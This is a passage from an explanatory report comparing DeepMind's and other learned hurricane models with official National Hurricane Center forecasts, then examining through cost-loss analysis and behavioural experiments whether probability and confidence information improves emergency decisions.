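| Ocean and lead time | Track forecasts | Track error, official | Track error, DeepMind | Wind error, official | Wind error, DeepMind |
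|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | 135 | 91 km | 77 km | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 151 km | 123 km | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 312 km | 321 km | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 116 | 76 km | 72 km | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 97 km | 84 km | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 207 km | 162 km | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model was better on track in most rows, while the official forecast was better on wind in the eastern Pacific. The five-day rows depend on very few storms. The center can issue and later check about 20 five-day forecasts for a storm that lasts ten days, so 59 forecasts could come from three storms. The center also scores a forecast only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the time the forecast was for, so a model is not penalized for wrongly predicting that a dying storm will last two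 more days.

The lead of DeepMind's hurricane model in track forecasting grew in 2026. Through September 6, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. The figures include no Atlantic hurricanes because the season's first, Isaias, formed in October.

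### How forecasters combine the models

The center's specialists start from consensus forecasts, which combine several models. The simplest is an average. A more elaborate one, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects its usual biases. Calculating these weights requires a record of past errors, which a new model lacks. The center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus forecasts in 2026, after a season of experience with it.

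Averaging forecasts reduces error when the models make different mistakes. If a learned model puts landfall 40 kilometres too far east and a physics-based one puts it 100 kilometres too far west, their average is only 30 kilometres off. If both are too far west by those distances, the average is 70 kilometres off, worse than the learned model alone. Wallace Hogsett, the National Hurricane Center's science and operations officer, argues in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the two kinds of model have different types of error, and that these differences help forecasters judge the range of possible outcomes.

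Conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and Isaias came ashore there as a Category 2 storm, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). A plain average would have been less accurate than DeepMind's forecast because it would have put landfall between the two places, so specialists still have to judge when to depart from the average.

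The specialists also smooth out jumps between forecasts. Brown told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's track or strength from one run to the next. During Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts at first swung back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east, though DeepMind still had the smaller average track error. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that moves every six hours. The center's track errors are therefore an incomplete measure of what the specialists contribute.

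### What the center says about uncertainty

DeepMind's ensemble had up to 50 members in 2025 and has up to 1,000 in 2026. The center does not use the ensemble to draw its forecast cone, which marks where the middle of a storm will probably go. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that staff instead draw a circle around each forecast position, large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast's errors over the past five years. In 2026, the Atlantic radius is 176 kilometres at three days and 370 at five.

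The cone is thus very close to basic split conformal prediction with a 67% target, so every storm in an ocean gets circles of the same size, whether the models agree closely or differ by hundreds of kilometres. The cone also doesn't show a storm's strength. NOAA, the center's parent agency, is experimenting with Google on using the 1,000-member ensembles to calculate its wind-speed probabilities. These currently come from randomly simulated storm scenarios.

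Forecasters themselves estimate the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven, and the center checks how well calibrated these probabilities are. In 2025, the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. The seven-day probabilities were too low in the Atlantic when forecasters gave 10% to 30%, and in the eastern Pacific over most of the range.

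Researchers have also scored DeepMind's ensemble on its probabilities of rapid intensification, a rise in peak wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Local 10 reports that the ensemble was the best system in 2025 for forecasts two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter lead times, when officials make their last decisions. In September 2025, Google updated the software that tracks storms in the forecasts, so these scores may mix two versions of the system.

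Neither Hogsett's account nor the verification report describes an OOD detector. Specialists do some of a detector's work by comparing the models with aircraft and satellite observations of the storm. This can reveal a poor starting point, but not whether the model has learned how such a storm develops. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ that forecasters are a little uncomfortable using a model when they don't know why it gets the right answer.

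*Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (Kieu, 2026) argues that forecasting intensity requires detailed data, and that observations over the open ocean, where storms often strengthen, are too sparse to provide it. Hurricane Polo, for example, grew from a tropical storm to Category 5 within 24 hours off Mexico in September 2026. Yet Google DeepMind's model forecasts intensity well from data with cells 28 kilometres wide, and the company calls the reason an open research question. Until someone explains why the model works, its good average scores are weak evidence of how it will perform on a storm unlike those in the record.

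### Missed and false forecasts

Every kind of system has documented errors. The verification report, KJZZ and Local 10 are the sources for most of those in the table. ECMWF's newsletter describes the miss by its own learned ensemble.

| Storm | Error | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Erick, June 2025 | Too little strengthening before landfall in Mexico | Official forecast, before the center used learned models |
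| Jerry, 2025 | Strengthening that did not happen | Official forecast |
| Melissa, October 2025 | Storm turned away too soon to reach Jamaica | Physics-based (the US model GFS) |
| Melissa, October 2025 | No rapid intensification | Learned (ECMWF's ensemble) |
| Isaias, October 2026 | Early landfall forecasts too far west | Conventional models |

None of the systems in the table issues warnings by itself, because the center's specialists decide what the public hears. For Melissa, other guidance made up for the two models' errors. Slides from NOAA show that four days before landfall, the official forecast had a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a position error of only 20 kilometres. Some members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also forecast the rapid strengthening. A forecaster who had only ECMWF's learned ensemble would have had no such warning, because its members missed the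 strengthening.

In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut its learned model's 2025 intensity error to a third in retrospective tests. The correction applies only to the single forecast, so Lowry advises forecasters to remain wary of weak storms in the learned ensemble, which professionals use more.

The center measures its own misses and false alarms with the critical success index:

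CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If forecasters correctly predict 10 episodes of rapid intensification, miss 10 and raise five false alarms, the index is 10/25, or 0.4. For 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models in the comparison and detected more episodes. But Cangialosi and colleagues calculated the index for storms that did intensify rapidly, so it favours the forecasts that predict rapid strengthening most readily, as in the forecaster's dilemma.

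### Missing comparisons and outcomes

The best-known operational success of a learned model is the forecast of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025 as the strongest hurricane on record to make landfall there. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) states that the company's model forecast a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and near 100% three days ahead. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the National Hurricane Center had never before forecast that a Category 1 hurricane would reach Category 5, and that its forecasters cited the model as a reason for their confidence.

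One storm can't show whether the 80% chance of reaching Category 5 was calibrated, since a model that gave every young Caribbean storm the same chance would have looked just as good on Melissa. Both Hogsett and a Google DeepMind representative warned against judging the model by a single storm.

The benefit to people is even harder to establish. Google DeepMind credits the model, along with physics-based models and aircraft, with helping to give Jamaica unprecedented lead time to evacuate. Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and 95 across the region, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). Nobody knows how many would have died if forecasters had not had the learned model, because that outcome can't be observed.

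A comparison with earlier years is a poor substitute. In the Atlantic, the official three-day wind error rose from an average of 10.9 knots in 2020 to 2024 to 15.8 knots in 2025, the first season with learned models. The storms were also harder to forecast. The center allows for this by comparing its error, e_f, with the error of a simple baseline, e_b, which uses only a storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms:

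skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

The baseline's error rose from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, so the official forecast's skill increased from 43% to 50%. This increase doesn't measure the effect of the learned models, because forecasts had been improving for years before them, other models changed too, and the baseline explains only 50% to 69% of the yearly variation in official wind errors.

The center could get closer by calculating the same consensus forecasts with and without DeepMind's model for every storm in a season. Forecasters would still have access to every forecast during an emergency. The comparison would measure the model's effect on the consensus, but not on the specialists' judgment or on what people do after a warning.

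Manzini and colleagues have no ground inspections against which to score the drone system's labels from Hurricanes Debby and Helene. They checked the labels only against the images the model had used, which can miss damage inside a house. They list agreement with ground inspections as a condition for trusting future versions. Those inspections would also make it possible to test whether the model's confidence scores are informative.

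## Whether uncertainty information improves emergency decisions

A probability or forecast range helps in an emergency only if it leads to a better decision. Decision theory has a simple rule for turning a probability into a choice, and the same rule shows which errors in the probability do the most harm.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting a town costs C, and that a flood causes a loss of L if the town is unprotected. The town pays C whether or not the flood comes. Without protection, its expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the flood. The town should therefore act when

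p > C/L

NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* gives the same threshold for users of ensemble forecasts. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the event's probability exceeds 10%. The US Federal Aviation Administration already uses a similar threshold in air traffic control, rerouting aircraft when the probability of thunderstorms passes a preset level (NOAA, 2021).

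If protection costs 1 and prevents a flood loss of 20, it is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 5%. Suppose the true chance is 10% but the model estimates 2%. The town does not act, and its expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2, instead of the 1 that protection would have cost. The opposite error does less harm. If the true chance is 2% and the model estimates 10%, the town spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4.

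A model can have a better (lower) average Brier score than another and still lead to worse decisions. Disasters cause large losses, so a town should protect itself even when the probability is low, and its decision often depends on whether the model gives a rare event a 2% or a 10% chance. If the model estimates 40% when the true chance is 60%, the error is harmless because the town protects itself either way. The Brier score still penalizes this error more. On average, a wrong probability raises the score by the square of the error, which is 0.04 here but only 0.0064 when the model estimates 2% instead of 10%.

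The ratio of cost to loss also determines whether misses or false alarms matter more. In the comparison of 2022 heat records, the physics-based model HRES forecast 152 records for every 100 that occurred and missed 47 of the 100. The learned model Aurora forecast 38 and missed 73. Suppose a city pays 1 for protection each time a model forecasts a record and loses 20 each time the model misses one. Per 100 records, the city would pay 152 + 47 × 20 = 1,092 with HRES and 38 + 73 × 20 = 1,498 with Aurora. If a miss cost only 2, the totals would be 246 with HRES and 184 with Aurora. The totals are equal when a miss costs about 4.4 times as much as protection. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* reports a similar pattern for some cities in southern Europe, where HRES's greater sensitivity suits users whose protection costs little compared with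 their losses.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether forecasts with similar average scores lead to similar decisions. They compared temperature forecasts for Europe in 2021 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and ArchesWeatherGen, a learned ensemble, which had similar average CRPS. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers using forecasts 15 days ahead to decide whether to protect crops from frost. With the learned ensemble, costs were up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which only severe cold kills, but up to 11% higher for crops that mild cold kills. In a similar test of heat protection, the learned ensemble cut costs by up to 9% at the highest temperatures.

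The learned ensemble thus did better at the more extreme thresholds, unlike the learned models in the tests on record-breaking weather. But temperatures of −4°C and 38°C, though rare in much of Europe, don't necessarily break records. Raeth and Ludwig also invented the cost functions and assumed that every user follows the forecast exactly. They scored the two ensembles against different reference data, which could account for some of the difference.

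Real people do not always follow warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add the probability q that people act on a warning. The expected cost of issuing one is then

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

In the town's example, with a 10% chance of flooding and 60% compliance, the expected cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, compared with 1 for full protection and 2 for none.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

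A damage map contains thousands of predictions, more than a team can check by hand. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between the share of cases the model answers (coverage) and its error rate on those cases (risk). Coverage has a different meaning for predicted ranges, where it is the share of ranges that contain the truth.

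To draw the curve, researchers sort labelled cases by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident tenth, the most confident fifth, and so on. An invented model that grades 10,000 buildings might have these results:

| Buildings the model answers | Errors among them | Error rate | Buildings passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% | 0 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 2,000 |
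| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 5,000 |

If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was correct, its error rate on the remaining buildings would stay at 15% no matter how many it referred to reviewers, and reviewing its least confident predictions would be no better than reviewing buildings at random.

Suppose a team chooses the middle row and has five reviewers, who each need a minute per building. They finish in less than seven hours. If the model's confidence then falls below the threshold for 9,000 of 10,000 buildings in an unfamiliar disaster, the same reviewers need 30 hours each, almost four working days, but rescue teams want the map within a day. A similar problem arose in the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues, where the weighted conformal method gave no finite range for 85% of severely shifted cases.

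Lowering the confidence threshold would shorten the queue, but the team could not tell how many more errors it would be accepting, because its error curve came from earlier disasters. To find out, it could have the reviewers first label 300 random buildings, which takes them an hour, and draw a new curve from those labels.

The team can also reorder the queue by the expected harm from a wrong grade. If a shed has a 45% chance of a wrong grade and the mistake would do 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.45. If a hospital has a 10% chance of a wrong grade and the mistake would do 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 2, so reviewers should check the hospital first even though the model is more confident about its grade.

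A map can contain many errors even when few predictions are queued for review. On heavily clouded satellite images, many wrong predictions had high confidence, so a model with a fixed confidence threshold would have kept them.

### Road salting with and without probabilities

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied whether people without special training can use probabilities. They used a road-salting game, which LeClerc (2014) describes in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Participants played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17%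 or more.

The participants were 304 introductory psychology students, who could win a few dollars by playing well. All of them saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days in 100. Another group saw advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule.

LeClerc measured each group's expected costs against those of a perfect player. The group given only a temperature forecast lost an extra $330 a night on average, compared with $223 for the group given percentages and $205 for the group given frequencies. The advice group lost an extra $293, although following the advice every time would have cost nothing extra. When LeClerc doubled the forecast errors, every group did worse, but the groups given probabilities worsened less.

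These figures come from participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with the less accurate ones, probabilities made no significant difference, so the benefit may depend on people's early experience with a forecast.

Participants given percentages also did worse than those given only a temperature when the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, just high enough to justify salting. They failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51%. LeClerc asked 226 participants about their strategy, and only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those with percentages who reported a threshold for salting put it at 31% on average, well above the risk on these nights. In a later experiment, a percentage together with advice lowered costs overall, but participants still failed to salt on 60% of nights in the 17% to 23% range.

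### A rare and severe event

The drawback was worse for a rare event. In another version of the game, LeClerc added one night when the temperature might fall to 0°F (−18°C) or below. A special salt cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 penalty, so the threshold for buying it was again 17%. One group saw the chance of such cold as a percentage, another saw how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, and a third saw only a temperature. The table shows the share of each group that bought the special salt.

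| Chance of extreme cold | Worth protecting? | Percentage | Odds compared with a typical night | Temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% | Yes | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% | Yes | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% | Yes | 29% | 91% | 83% |

Participants given percentages made the best decisions on ordinary nights but the worst on the most important night. Relative odds led far more people to protect the roads, but also led 41% to do so when it wasn't worthwhile. Each participant faced the rare event only once, and each cell of the table represents about 24 people, so the individual figures are rough. The temperature-only group saw forecasts of 2°F to 5°F on the nights that justified protection, which may have seemed alarming in themselves.

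Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, also found that people given probabilities made fewer correct decisions to shelter than people without them when the chance of a tornado was low, and more when it was high. These effects cancelled out when the warning area included every place with at least a 10% chance. When the boundary was at about 30%, people given probabilities made better decisions overall. In interviews, people who had experienced tornadoes said they would not shelter at 10%, but would look for more information and pass it on.

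Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. A town that acts on a flood probability of exactly 5% will see no flood 19 times out of 20. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, examined how false alarms affect people in the road-salting game. LeClerc's dissertation reports that people made the worst decisions when the advice produced the most false alarms. Adding a probability to the advice made people more likely to follow it, while a modest change in the false-alarm rate did not.

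### Experiments with emergency managers

Emergency managers handle uncertain forecasts more often than students do, but the wording of a forecast can still affect their decisions. *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts* (Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 231 US county emergency managers about imaginary floods. Some read that a flood could destroy "1 out of every 10" of 1,000 homes, and others that there was a "0.1 probability" of homes being destroyed. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan, 68% of the first group chose one of the top three points, compared with 39% of the second.

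A careful reader might interpret the two wordings differently, although Wernstedt and colleagues treat them as equivalent. "1 out of every 10" can be read to mean that 100 homes will be lost, while a "0.1 probability" can be read to mean that there will probably be no damage. Some of the difference in responses may therefore reflect how the managers interpreted the forecast, not difficulty with numbers. Either way, the forecaster's choice of wording would have affected the response.

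In another question, the managers chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected result. When the certain plan was described as saving 25 of 100 homes, 65% chose it. When the same plan was described as destroying 75, only 9% did. The managers also worried about their jobs much more if they ignored a forecast and the flood came (64%) than if they acted and it didn't (18%). This gives them a reason to act at low probabilities, even when the cost-loss rule wouldn't justify it.

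Dormady, Fasano and colleagues (2023), in *Determining hurricane evacuations*, gave 81 emergency managers and other safety officials and 227 students forecasts from Hurricane Rita in 2005 without naming the storm. The participants decided whether, when and where to order an evacuation as new advisories arrived. The researchers varied how much information each person got, such as wind speeds and possible tracks. Arenschield reports in *Officials Leading Hurricane Response Need 'Risk Literacy'* that the fullest forecasts led to evacuation orders that gave people 16.6 to 22.8 more hours to leave.

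The participants who were better with numbers relied more on information about probability, gave communities 8.8 more hours and ordered far fewer unnecessary evacuations. Dormady and colleagues did not experimentally vary participants' skill with numbers, so the result does not establish that training would have the same effect. The fuller forecasts also contained information other than uncertainty. Because Rita came ashore, the experiment could not measure how often fuller forecasts would lead officials to evacuate for a storm that turns away.

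### Working with an AI's confidence

In the weather experiments, the probabilities were accurate by design, but a damage model's confidence scores may be badly wrong. Several experiments have examined the effect of such errors on users, though on everyday tasks. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes two experiments with 126 people each, who identified cities from photographs with help from an AI. A third of them had a well-calibrated AI, a third an overconfident one and a third an underconfident one. Both kinds of miscalibration made the collaboration less effective.

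People's confidence in their own judgment can also shift towards the confidence an AI displays, as it did in the experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people who received advice from an AI rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. The gap between correct and incorrect advice was only about half as large, at 5.8 against 5.7, so the AI's certainty affected their confidence more than its correctness did. The differences are small, but they suggest that a confidently wrong model could make people more sure of bad decisions.

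Better calibration of the AI may not be enough to improve decisions. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities and calibrated frequencies. Calibration alone helped little, but presenting the calibrated values as frequencies made people less overconfident. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) instead calibrated people's confidence in their own judgments. People then more often went with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and made fewer errors of their own. This did not reduce the AI's errors, and following the more confident judgment is a poor strategy when a model is overconfident about an unfamiliar disaster.

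*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that a miscalibrated AI can improve people's own calibration, and *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* cites earlier work in which overconfident suggestions made people's final answers more accurate. But miscalibration did harm in the experiments with city photographs, so the best confidence value to display seems to depend on the people and the task. Designers would need to know how responders react before deliberately adjusting a model's confidence, and an adjustment that helps in ordinary cases could do harm in rare ones.

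Prediction sets list several possible answers instead of giving a single confident label. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a set is not well defined. A 90% set containing "slightly damaged" and "heavily damaged" does not give the probability of each grade, which the cost-loss rule requires. An inspector deciding whether a family can go home would still have to guess those probabilities.

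The case for showing probabilities is strongest when they are accurate and well above the threshold for action. When probabilities are low, a model's errors can add to people's tendency to dismiss small risks. Suppose the threshold is 5%, the true chance is 20% and the model estimates 10%. The estimate still justifies action, but many people would not act on it. A clear recommendation beside the number could help, although advice did not eliminate this reluctance in the road-salting game.

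### The lack of evidence from real disasters

None of these experiments measured outcomes in a real disaster. Participants risked a few dollars, answered survey questions or replayed a past storm, while officials in a disaster face tired staff, conflicting advice and lives at stake.

Gellman et al. (2024) studied real hurricanes, using millions of phone movement records to see who evacuated. They estimated the costs of evacuating but did not test whether uncertainty information improved people's choices. On average, these costs were about a tenth of the value of the lives lost, but occasionally they were higher than that value. If these figures are a fair guide to the cost-loss ratio (C/L), an evacuation threshold of about 10% would be reasonable on average but much too low for some communities.
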